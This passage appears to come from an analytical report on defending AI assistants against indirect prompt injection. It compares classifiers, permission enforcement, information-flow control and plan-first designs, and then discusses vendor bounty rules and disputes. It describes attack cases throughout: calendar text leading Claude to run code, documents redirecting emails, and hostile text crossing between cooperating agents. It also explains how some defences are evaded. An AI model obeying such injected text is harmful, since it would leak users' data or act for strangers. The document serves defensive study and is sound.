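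The first stage alone would wrongly block 8.5% of ordinary calls, and users interrupted that often would probably turn the check off. The second stage reduces the false alarm rate to 0.4%, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

The August article includes a test that provides little evidence of how well auto mode's classifier stops prompt injection. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models with auto mode, and none of the attempts succeeded. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The researchers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to auto mode. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automatic review. Auto-review reduced the success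 rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, preventing roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

Evidence from everyday use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

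Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions, but its comparison is persuasive for the ordinary Claude Code user who clicks through dozens of prompts. The comparison doesn't show that a classifier does better than a careful person, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems. All of the August data come from coding, but the October change extended the default to people who connect their mail and documents, and Anthropic's article gives no separate error rates for that use.

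Mail may be a harder test because the classifier never sees the results of earlier calls. If the user asks the model to "reply to everyone who asked about the invoice", the addresses come from messages the classifier can't read, so it can't tell someone who asked from a stranger the model added because of hostile text. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of gap and accepts it to keep hostile text away from the classifier. A user who knows the customers could spot the stranger on a card that listed the recipients.

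Attackers can also practise against a classifier, as Nasr and colleagues did against detectors, and reuse a message that works. Tired people make more mistakes, but the same message won't fool all of them.

These differences favour dividing the work between a classifier and the user. The classifier can review the hundreds of calls no one would read, and the user can be asked about only the few actions that are hard to undo and easy to describe, such as deleting a folder or emailing someone new. Anthropic already recommends part of this to Cowork users. It tells them that they shouldn't expect to check every command, but that they should switch to manual approval before sending messages or making purchases. It also tells them that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including actions they never saw.

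## Enforcing permissions outside the model

Attackers can test attacks against a classifier, and a tired user may approve almost anything. Another approach is to assume that hostile text will sometimes deceive the model, and to use ordinary code to limit what the model can do when that happens. The code checks which tool the model is calling, what the arguments are, and sometimes which document an argument came from, without having to detect attacks.

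Enforcing permissions outside the model works only if every tool call passes through the enforcement code and nothing the model writes can change the rules. Somebody also has to write rules that stop attacks without stopping the user's work, which is often harder.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "send the report to Bob". The assistant also opens a shared project document, where an attacker has listed their own address as Bob's new one. If Bob is in the user's contacts, the assistant can send the report without relying on the document. But if only the document gives an address for Bob, the assistant has to use text that an attacker may have written, and most defences either block the task or risk sending the report to the wrong person.

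### Taking tools away

The simplest limit is to remove a tool. Removing any of the three conditions in Meta's Rule of Two would prevent the theft. For example, if the assistant can't send email, nothing in the document can make it email the report to anyone. It can still draft the message, but the user has to pick Bob from their own address book and send it.

The main case in everyday use is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for Enterprise, education and healthcare plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting has these effects:

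- ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests out of OpenAI's network.
- ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web.
- Deep Research and agent mode don't work.
- Users can't let code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window, access the network.
- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but it can still work on files the user uploads.

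These restrictions cover the image and web-address routes that researchers used in their attacks from 2023 to 2025. The restrictions might not have blocked the two routes that Check Point published in 2026. Both ran through the code runtime, which ChatGPT apparently still uses for uploaded files.

On personal and self-serve Business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks connected apps' live access to outside services and their write actions where either conflicts with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable any action in an app they don't trust, or any write action whose result an attacker might see. It classes reads in trusted apps as medium risk, along with write actions whose results only trusted people can see. By that standard, a tool that can email the report to any address is high risk, while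 one that posts it in a closed team channel is medium risk.

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and users can switch it off for a single chat. OpenAI fixed a bypass of Lockdown Mode on 18 September 2026, and the details became public in November.

### Checking each call against a policy

A policy can leave the email-sending tool available but restrict how the assistant uses it. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid tool calls depending on their arguments. One rule might allow `send_email` only when the recipient is `bob@example.com`. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. After a blocked call, the model receives an error message and can carry on with the rest of the task.

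Writing such a list by hand for every request would be tedious, so Progent has a language model write it from the user's words before the assistant reads any outside text. The model may propose changes as results come in, and hostile text could influence those proposals. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy allows no calls that the current one doesn't, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval.

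If Bob is in the user's contacts, the first policy can include his address. The document may cause the policy-writing model to add the attacker's address, but the solver detects that this allows a new call, and Progent requests approval.

The guarantee is much weaker if Bob's address appears only in the document, because the policy may then have to start by allowing any recipient. If the model reads the document and then proposes to allow only the attacker's address, the new policy only narrows the set of allowed calls. It therefore satisfies the guarantee, Progent applies it without requiring approval, and the report goes to the attacker.

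On AgentDojo, the simulated-assistant benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks completed. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approves every expansion, so the 1.0% mostly measures how well the model writes policies and provides little evidence about the solver. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a user would see far fewer prompts than if they had to approve every call.

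*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that people make mistakes writing such policies by hand, and that a model that updates them must still filter out hostile instructions. The solver addresses the second problem for updates that expand the policy, but not for harmful choices within the existing limits.

A company can also set the limits itself. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, who work at the data company Redpanda, describe a boundary between the assistant and the outside service. Whoever is responsible for the data sets the most that any assistant may do with it. Whoever builds a particular assistant can narrow this limit but can't widen it. Each call goes through these steps:

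1. The boundary identifies the assistant from information that the model can't alter.
2. It translates the call into an operation on particular records and fields.
3. It denies the call, holds it for an outside decision, or permits it.
4. It can narrow a permitted request, for example to fewer records.
5. It filters the response before the model reads it, by dropping records, removing fields or masking text.

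With such a boundary, a company could allow confidential reports to go only to its own addresses. This would block the attacker's outside address wherever the model found it. The model could still send the report to the wrong colleague because of the document, since the rule allows any address within the company. The boundary could also remove salaries from the report before the model received it, which would limit the harm from any later mistake.

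The researchers tested the boundary with four models on simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. A trial failed if protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden action took effect. With six data-handling rules in the prompt but no boundary, 57.6% of trials failed. Adding the boundary reduced the failure rate to 0.2%. When each group of related scenarios had equal weight, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

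The prompt rules reduced exact leaks in final answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still entered the model's context in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules. Once the data is in the context, the model can still put it in a later tool call.

The boundary also lowered the share of tasks that a model judged fulfilled, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of this loss was intended, because the test counted forbidden operations as unfulfilled tasks. Only 5 of the 71 tasks needed no restriction, which is too few to estimate how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work.

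### Tracking where data came from

Rules about a tool call's arguments can check that an address belongs to the company, but they don't record who supplied it. Information-flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity, and blocks calls that would use or release the data wrongly.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) attach two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything that combines the two is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and combined data may go only to people on every list. For example, if the list for a report is Anna, Bob and the user, and the list for the project notes is Bob, Carol and the user, then a message that draws on both may go only to Bob and the user.

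Before a tool call, code can check two rules:

- The decision to make a consequential call, and the call's arguments, must be trusted.
- If R is the set of recipients and S the set of people who may read the data, then R ⊆ S must hold.

The attacker's address fails the integrity rule because it comes from an untrusted document. It also fails the confidentiality rule, since the attacker isn't on the report's list of readers.

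The confidentiality rule is especially useful when only the document gives Bob's address. His real address is then as untrusted as the attacker's, so the integrity rule blocks both. If the report's sharing list already includes Bob's address, the confidentiality rule can allow it and still block the attacker's. By itself, though, the confidentiality rule would also let the document redirect the report to Anna, who is allowed to read it but whom the user didn't mention.

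The integrity rule severely limits an ordinary assistant, because one untrusted email makes the whole context and every later call untrusted. To avoid this, Costa and colleagues built FIDES, which stores untrusted data in variables. The main model sees only a variable's name and can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. If the task requires reading them, a second model without tools reads them and stores its answer in a new variable. FIDES can then require that a message's recipient be trusted while allowing the message to contain untrusted text.

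The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

| Area | Ordinary assistant, no rules | Ordinary assistant, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four areas, the rules halved the ordinary assistant's completion rate, from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only part of the loss, reaching 50%. It did worse in travel because many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway, so the variables added complications without much benefit. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But a better model can't recover every lost task, because many of the banking tasks ask the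 assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids.

With the rules on, no real injection succeeded against either the ordinary assistant or FIDES. Without them, 152 succeeded against the ordinary assistant and 21 against FIDES, so hiding data prevented most of these attacks, but the guarantee comes from the rules. Stopping every attack also depended on unusually good labels, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A company doesn't know in advance where attackers will write, so it would have to mark more fields as untrusted, which blocks more work, or risk missing some.

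FIDES also doesn't prevent the assistant from leaking private data through its choice of actions. If the assistant emails Bob only when a private report shows a loss, anyone who sees that it sent an email learns something about the report, even if the email is empty. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would rule out almost any visible action after the assistant has read private data.

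*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which is coarser because it labels whole tools instead of individual values. It uses mandatory access control, meaning that a central policy that the model can't override applies to every tool call. SEAgent also records which tools and models have passed information to one another during a request. One of its four sample rules blocks moderately or highly sensitive write actions after a tool has returned unverified outside content. If the tool that opens the shared document is labeled as returning such content, and sending email counts as sensitive, SEAgent won't send the report to anyone, including Bob.

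In Ji and colleagues' tests, SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.14% to 0%, and its policy checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. Ji and colleagues report two false alarms in one test, but they measured false alarms on a different benchmark, API-Bank, and give no completion rate for AgentDojo. The ordinary assistant's results under Costa and colleagues' rules suggest that SEAgent would also block many legitimate AgentDojo tasks.

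### Planning before reading

If the assistant decides what to do before it reads any outside text, that text can't add steps to the plan. Willison proposed a design of this kind in 2023, with one model that plans and another that reads. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds a form of information-flow control. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

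1. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted content. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it asks a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a variable that the planning model doesn't see.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", although they aren't the unforgeable references that Hardy recommended.
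5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

If only the shared document gives Bob's address, the planning model might write this program:

```
notes = read_file("project notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
report = read_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

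The attacker can't make this program send a second email or open another file, because the planning model finished writing it before the notes were read. But the attacker can change the value of `address`, and the program will then send the report to the wrong person unless the policy blocks addresses that come from the notes.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the assistant to give a relative access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. A guest's text in that message replaced the ID, so CaMeL gave the wrong person access even though its plan was correct. The researchers don't say whether they had set a policy for the ID argument. A strict policy would have stopped the attack but would also have refused a genuine ID from the same message.

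If Bob is in the user's contacts, the problem mostly disappears, because the planning model can look him up there and the policy can require an address from the contacts. But this assumes that the request comes from the user. In the RovoBlast attack, a link put the attacker's text into the chat box, where a planning model would have treated it as the user's request.

In AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). However, Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an assistant can complete and requires changes to the assistant's internal design, whereas Progent can sit between an existing assistant and its tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that CaMeL's interpreter inherits troublesome features of Python, and recommends a language designed for security.

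#### Assistants that call other assistants

CaMeL's protection can fail when one assistant gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three assistants that each ran CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database assistant for information about job applicants, then asked a messaging assistant to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator treated the database's contents as untrusted but pasted the summary into its instruction to the messaging assistant, which treated the whole instruction as a trusted request from its user. Hostile text from the database therefore reached the messaging assistant's planning model, which added an email to an outsider.

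Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and data separately, so that the receiving assistant's planning model never reads the data. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of assistants, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each assistant, and 0.0% with the separate channels. These tests set no policies on arguments. Separating the channels made little difference because the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap between assistants, which an attacker who knew the design could target deliberately.

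#### Checking the plan before it runs

Because CaMeL's policies check each call as it happens, they can't easily express a requirement about the whole task, such as "resolve this ticket before you finish". They may also detect a problem only after the assistant has done most of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of its possible paths and checks all of them before any tool runs. For the program above, a rule against untrusted recipients would reject the plan before the assistant opened any files. CaMeLoT then sends a description of the failing path to the planning model, which can try to repair the program. It simplifies loops to keep the check manageable, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

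#### Letting small facts through

A plan written in advance works badly when the next step depends on what a document says. For such tasks, *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) has the reading model send limited answers back to the planning model. An answer can be a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, but never free text, so it has no room for an instruction.

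The reading model could, for example, choose the report's recipient from a list of the user's contacts. The attacker's address isn't on the list, so the model can't choose it, whatever the document contains. Text in the document could still lead the model to choose Carol instead of Bob, the correct recipient. If Bob isn't in the contacts, the model can't choose him either.

Jacob and colleagues built three assistants this way and compared each with an unprotected version.

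| Task | Completed, unprotected | Completed, protected | Attacks succeeded, unprotected | Attacks succeeded, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Protection did not reduce performance when the information an assistant needed fit into a few numbers or time slots. The shopping assistant received two scores for each customer review, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. A bug report is harder to reduce to file numbers, line numbers and a category, and the protected assistant fixed about a third fewer bugs. Developers also have to design an answer format for each kind of task, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to settle on one for bug reports.

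### Guarantees, costs and who writes the rules

The attack rates in these studies are a poor basis for choosing between the systems, because the models and tests differ and most of the attacks were fixed in advance. Fixed attacks made many defences look stronger than they were, and Nasr and colleagues later broke them. The code's guarantees are more informative, provided that its assumptions hold.

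| System | What the code guarantees | Who writes the rules | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode | Disabled features can't send data out | OpenAI, plus administrators for apps in managed workspaces | Loss of the disabled features |
| Progent | The set of allowed calls can't grow without approval | A language model, with optional human review | Approval for 6% of policy updates |
| Redpanda's boundary | An assistant can't exceed the data owner's limits | The data owner, then the assistant's builder | Tasks judged fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9% |
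| FIDES | Labelled data can't flow directly into a forbidden call | Whoever labels the data and sets rules for each tool | Average completion fell from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o |
| SEAgent | A call that matches a forbidden flow doesn't run | Developers, with a language model's help in labelling tools | Two false alarms on API-Bank |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan | Developers, as Python functions | Some loss of completed tasks |
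| Type-directed separation | Free text from outside can't reach the planning model | The assistant's developer, who designs the permitted answers | None in two tests; bug fixes fell from 68.3% to 45.0% |

By default, Progent blocks a tool call that no rule covers, while SEAgent allows it. A forgotten rule therefore interrupts the user's work under Progent but can let an attack through under SEAgent.

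No single party is well placed to write all the rules. A user knows that a report should go to Bob but probably can't write a policy function. The company knows which reports are confidential but not what a particular user wants today. A language model can write a rule from the user's request in seconds, but it may misunderstand the request. Progent can combine fixed company rules with rules that a model writes for the current task. The company rules take precedence, and the model's rules cover only what they leave open. Redpanda's boundary ranks rules in a similar way, but a person writes the rules for each assistant.

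Most of these systems can also ask the user for approval when a rule blocks a useful action, which brings back the weaknesses of confirmation. For example, SEAgent can offer to "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception, with the same drawback as "Always allow" in Copilot.

### What correct enforcement still allows

Rules on tool calls don't stop a model from passing on false information. The report might go to the right Bob with a cover note that misstates its conclusions, because the document misled the model that wrote the note. Costa and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an email makes the assistant produce an empty summary. Shi and colleagues exclude from scope attacks that change only the assistant's text or steer it towards an attacker's product among several valid choices. OpenAI also warns that, in Lockdown Mode, hostile instructions in an uploaded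 file could still cause a wrong answer. If the user acts on that answer, the rules can't block the harmful action because it doesn't go through the assistant's tool calls.

Removing a secret from the model's context doesn't always keep it secret. In 4 of 1,065 trials with Redpanda's boundary, the assistant revealed a protected email address it had never seen. It had worked out the address from the person's name and the company's usual format. In another trial, the assistant searched on a hidden email field and reported how many records matched. The response contained no addresses, but a series of such counts can reveal them. Millstone and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries or giving only approximate counts, but they tested neither.

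A rule can also protect the wrong thing. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL mathematically and proves that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value that the system labels as trusted. Its example policy for an email requires a trusted subject and body, but accepts a recipient's address taken from an untrusted message. Under that policy, an attacker couldn't change the user's message but could have it sent to someone else, even with correct labels and a valid proof.

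Companies that find the rules too restrictive will be tempted to relax them. With GPT-4o, even FIDES completed only about half of AgentDojo's tasks under its policies. If an administrator marked the shared document as trusted, the system would complete some of the remaining tasks, but the code would also accept the attacker's address as a trusted recipient.

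## What vendors count as a vulnerability, and who must fix it

If an attacker then redirected the report, the vendor could fairly reply that its code had followed the administrator's rule. Vendors sometimes give a similar reply when nobody has written such a rule, saying that the user granted the access and the assistant worked as intended. A vendor normally repairs anything it accepts as a vulnerability, but customers have to work around whatever it considers normal behaviour.

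### How vendors respond to reports

| Response | Example | What customers still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repair on the vendor's servers | Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak | Install nothing, but perhaps check whether data leaked earlier |
| Withdrawal of a feature | OpenAI's removal of the package service that ChatGPT's code containers shared | Do without the feature |
| A new default | Zapier's confirmation step in 2023 | Read the confirmations and answer them |
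| A warning label | OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels | Decide whether to accept the risk |
| A changed policy | OpenAI's 2023 rule that plugins must ask before acting | Rely on each developer to comply |
| Refusal | Anthropic's reply to LayerX about Claude Desktop Extensions | Restrict the extensions or remove them |

Since February 2026, OpenAI has put the same "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of features in ChatGPT, its coding assistant Codex and its browser Atlas. The labels address prompt injection in general and were not introduced in response to a single report. In Codex, the label appears on the screen where developers give the assistant internet access, with an explanation of what changes, what could go wrong and when access is appropriate. OpenAI reasons that the industry's protections don't yet fully cover these risks and that some users may be comfortable taking them.

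OpenAI will remove a label once it decides that protections are good enough for general use, but its announcement sets no threshold. The label also doesn't show how often attacks on the feature succeed, which is what users would most need to know when deciding whether to use it. Administrators can still use the labels to choose which features to switch off first.

A vendor that refuses to fix a problem may later change its position. OpenAI at first called the display of web images in ChatGPT a feature, but later added a check on the images.

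### What the bounty programmes reward

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and its rules are a fairly good guide to what a company regards as its own problem. The table compares how four companies treat indirect prompt injection.

| Company | Does it qualify? | What the researcher must show | Exclusions that matter here |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | A harmful action or a leak of sensitive information, at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks |
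| Anthropic | The rules don't mention it | A working attack on Anthropic's infrastructure or code | Jailbreaks and other problems with the model's responses |
| Google | Yes | Harm such as data theft or changes to a victim's account | "Known issues" in its coding tool Antigravity |
| Microsoft | Yes | A security impact on someone other than the attacker | Flaws that depend on the user's configuration |

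OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The first problem listed is prompt injection by a third party. The program's 50% success threshold saves staff from investigating attacks that worked once by chance, but it excludes some attacks that would do serious harm. A malicious message sent to 10,000 people that hijacked one assistant in ten would have about 1,000 victims, yet fall far short of the threshold. ShadowLeak would have qualified because it succeeded in every repeated test.

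The rules of Anthropic's public programme, last revised on 7 May 2026, are more open to interpretation. If hostile text gets a command past Claude Code's permission prompt, the researcher can point to a flaw in code. If the text gets Claude to use a tool it already has permission to use, Anthropic could treat the report as a problem with the model's responses, which the programme doesn't cover. Anthropic also makes users responsible for turning on auto-accept-edits mode, which lets Claude Code change any file in the current folder. Other software may then run those files, but Anthropic doesn't consider this a vulnerability.

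Google announced a separate bounty for AI products on 6 October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). Qualifying attacks include an injected prompt that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, and another that makes Google Home unlock a door, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. SecurityWeek reports rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in Google's flagship products, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data from them.

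Microsoft rates prompt injection by its effect and by how much the victim has to do. An attack that steals another user's data is "Critical" if it needs no interaction and "Important" if it needs a click or more. By this standard, an attack like RovoBlast, which began with a click on a link, would be rated less severe than EchoLeak even if both took the same documents.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists a maximum reward of $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, compared with $30,000 for code injection, an older kind of flaw. If a report qualifies for more than one reward, Microsoft pays the highest, so a prompt injection that leaks data might earn up to $12,000 as information disclosure.

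That programme covers the consumer version of Copilot, which researchers must test with a personal account. The version that reads a company's mail and files had its own bounty for only 30 days, from 17 February to 18 March 2026. Microsoft restricted that bounty to participants in a hacking event. Researchers could still report flaws at other times and might receive an award under Microsoft's general policy. The highest rewards for inference manipulation were the same in both programmes, although a hijacked work assistant can usually expose far more than a consumer one.

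A company can acknowledge a problem and still exclude it from rewards. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for types of flaw that it is already working to fix broadly. Anthropic is preparing a general fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt and expects to close many new reports about them as duplicates. Paying repeatedly for the same weakness would make little sense, but without a reward, researchers have less reason to show how much damage it can do before it is fixed.

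Companies also receive invalid reports. Google stopped accepting reports about product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by AI, and requires a working demonstration with each submission. This requirement is reasonable for prompt injection, because a description of hostile text doesn't show whether a current model will follow it.

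Vendors pay little or nothing for reports that lead only to a change in documentation. Anthropic may pay $100 for one, and Microsoft's bounty for the work version of Copilot excluded them. Researchers therefore have a financial reason to dispute a vendor's decision that a warning is enough.

### Two refusals

Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that people install on their own computers, much like browser extensions. Chrome runs its extensions in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer. Claude's extensions run without a sandbox, so some can read files or run commands.

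On 9 February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published a test in which its researchers asked Claude to check their latest Google Calendar events and "take care of" them. Text in one event led Claude to run code on the computer through another extension. In *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, LayerX reports that 50 extensions are affected and objects that no fixed safeguard stops a low-risk connector's data from reaching a connector that can execute code.

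Anthropic declined to fix the zero-click flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes the company's reply that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks the product is meant to withstand. Anthropic pointed out that users choose which servers to run and that their own permissions determine what the servers can access. A spokesperson added that the attack requires the victim to have intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic recommends the same caution as with any third-party software.

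LayerX itself scored the flaw 10.0, the maximum on a standard severity scale. The figure of more than 10,000 users is hard to interpret because LayerX doesn't show how many of them had connected a calendar and installed an extension that runs commands, or had turned off the prompts. Its advice not to use MCP connectors on any system "where security matters" goes well beyond what its test supports, since a remote connector that only reads mail can't run code on the user's computer.

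Neither side disputed what had happened. According to CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), they disagreed about whether vendors must ship locked-down products or companies' security chiefs must change the settings to suit their business.

Google gave a similar answer in 2025 about Antigravity, its AI coding tool. deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) describes a report of hostile text that triggered tool calls. Google replied that this was expected behaviour or a known issue, and outside its programme. Willison noted that Google's bug hunters page listed data theft and code execution by prompt injection, through Antigravity's browser agent, as known issues. Google could therefore pay for a report of email theft by prompt injection in one product but not for a report of the theft of a programmer's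 data in another.

In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger wrote that Google began publishing these issues only after researchers had started to report them, and guessed that its security team hadn't been ready for the tool's release. Rehberger found that data could leak through images, a problem OpenAI had begun to address in ChatGPT in 2023. Publishing the list was still better than rejecting the reports privately, because it let programmers keep valuable credentials away from the tool. Willison recommends giving coding assistants only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits.

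### Whether the user agreed to it

Anthropic's case against calling the LayerX finding a vulnerability can be set out in four premises:

1. The user installed the extension and allowed it to run without asking.
2. The extension used only access that the user had given it.
3. Claude chose and combined tools to carry out a request, as Anthropic designed it to do.
4. If a product works as designed, with access the user granted, a bad result isn't a vulnerability in the product.

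The case on the other side starts from the author of the calendar event:

1. A stranger can write the text of an event that appears in the user's calendar.
2. The user allowed the tools to run for the user's own purposes, and never agreed to carry out a stranger's instructions.
3. The host application knows that the text came from the calendar, and could stop it from leading to a command.
4. If a vendor could prevent a stranger from using its customer's authority and doesn't, the product has a vulnerability.

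The first two premises on each side are compatible. The user did permit the extension to run commands, but didn't specify whose instructions it could follow. This is the fourth condition for a confused deputy, that whoever gave the authority didn't intend this use of it. LayerX asks only for informed consent "at minimum once" before calendar data reaches a tool that runs code. Anthropic could reply that the user consented once, by turning off the prompts, but that reply works only if the user understood that the consent covered text from outsiders.

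Anthropic's third premise is partly right, because "take care of it" is a vague request. Someone who puts "run the backup" in their own calendar may want Claude to run it. So LayerX goes too far in claiming that there is no legitimate reason to pass calendar data to such a tool automatically. But an invitation from a stranger is different from a note the user wrote. Calendars normally record who organised an event, so the host application could use that to decide when to ask the user.

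The fourth premise in Anthropic's case is the weakest. If an ordinary calendar program ran code because an invitation contained instructions to do so, hardly anyone would accept that the user had agreed to this by installing the program. The comparison with third-party software therefore weakens Anthropic's case on balance. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also pay for reports of attacks in which a model uses valid access on an outsider's behalf, so they evidently don't accept "it worked as designed" as a general defence.

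The difficulty with the opposing case's third premise is that rules that stop outside text from influencing any sensitive call can also block a lot of ordinary work, as the results for FIDES showed. A much narrower rule would be enough for the LayerX case, though. The software would have to ask before running a command when the context contains text from someone else, even if the user has turned off other prompts. Some users would find this annoying, but it wouldn't require Anthropic to solve prompt injection.

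LayerX is right that this is a flaw in the product. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for treating it as less urgent than a severity score of 10.0 would warrant, because the attack works only with a combination of tools and settings that the user chose.

### Dividing the work

LayerX's principal researcher, Roy Paz, wants a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures each layer of an AI tool. A sensible way to divide responsibility is to give each task to the party that can see the danger and most easily prevent it.

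| Party | What it controls | What it should be responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Host application | The context, the execution of calls, and confirmations | Keeping outside text from triggering sensitive calls, including across connectors |
| Connector developer | Tools, their descriptions, and the handling of tokens | Narrow tools, accurate labels, and marking text that outsiders wrote |
| Outside service | Scopes, access checks and logs | Offering narrow scopes and recording which application acted |
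| Administrator | Approved connectors, accounts and actions | Removing access that the work doesn't need |
| User | Requests and approvals | Decisions on information the user could see and understand |

The host application's vendor gets the largest share of responsibility because it is often the only party that can see the whole attack, which may pass through two connectors that each worked correctly. The user usually can't see the hostile text, so making the user responsible would rarely prevent attacks.

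Several parties can share the blame for one incident. In the Azure DevOps attack, Microsoft's connector didn't mark pull request content as untrusted, the host applications acted on text hidden in it, and the reviewer's token granted more access than the review required. The token's excess access doesn't excuse Microsoft's omission, since many customers will never restrict their tokens.

The rules for reporting flaws don't fit this division well. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* doesn't cover systems that third parties operate, and refers researchers to those parties' own procedures. OpenAI requires anyone who tests MCP risks to comply with third parties' terms of service. Microsoft's bounty for work accounts excluded insecure agents that users had built. These limits are understandable, because a company can't invite people to attack somebody else's servers, but together they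 can leave researchers with no obvious place to report a flaw that arises from two companies' products. The maker of the host application would be the best first contact, since it can act even if neither connector changes.

### Flaws without a number

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number gives a flaw a shared name in a public catalogue. Companies use the numbers mainly to find out which of their installed programs need an update. Vendors of hosted services such as ChatGPT often don't assign one, because they repair their own servers and customers have nothing to install. EchoLeak was an exception and received a number.

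After such a repair, customers may still need to search their logs for the period when they were exposed, replace passwords that were in the affected mail, or tell people whose data could have leaked. A CVE entry can start this work automatically, because security teams and their software watch for new ones. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak without announcing it, so customers had no reason to review what their assistants had done until Radware published its findings.

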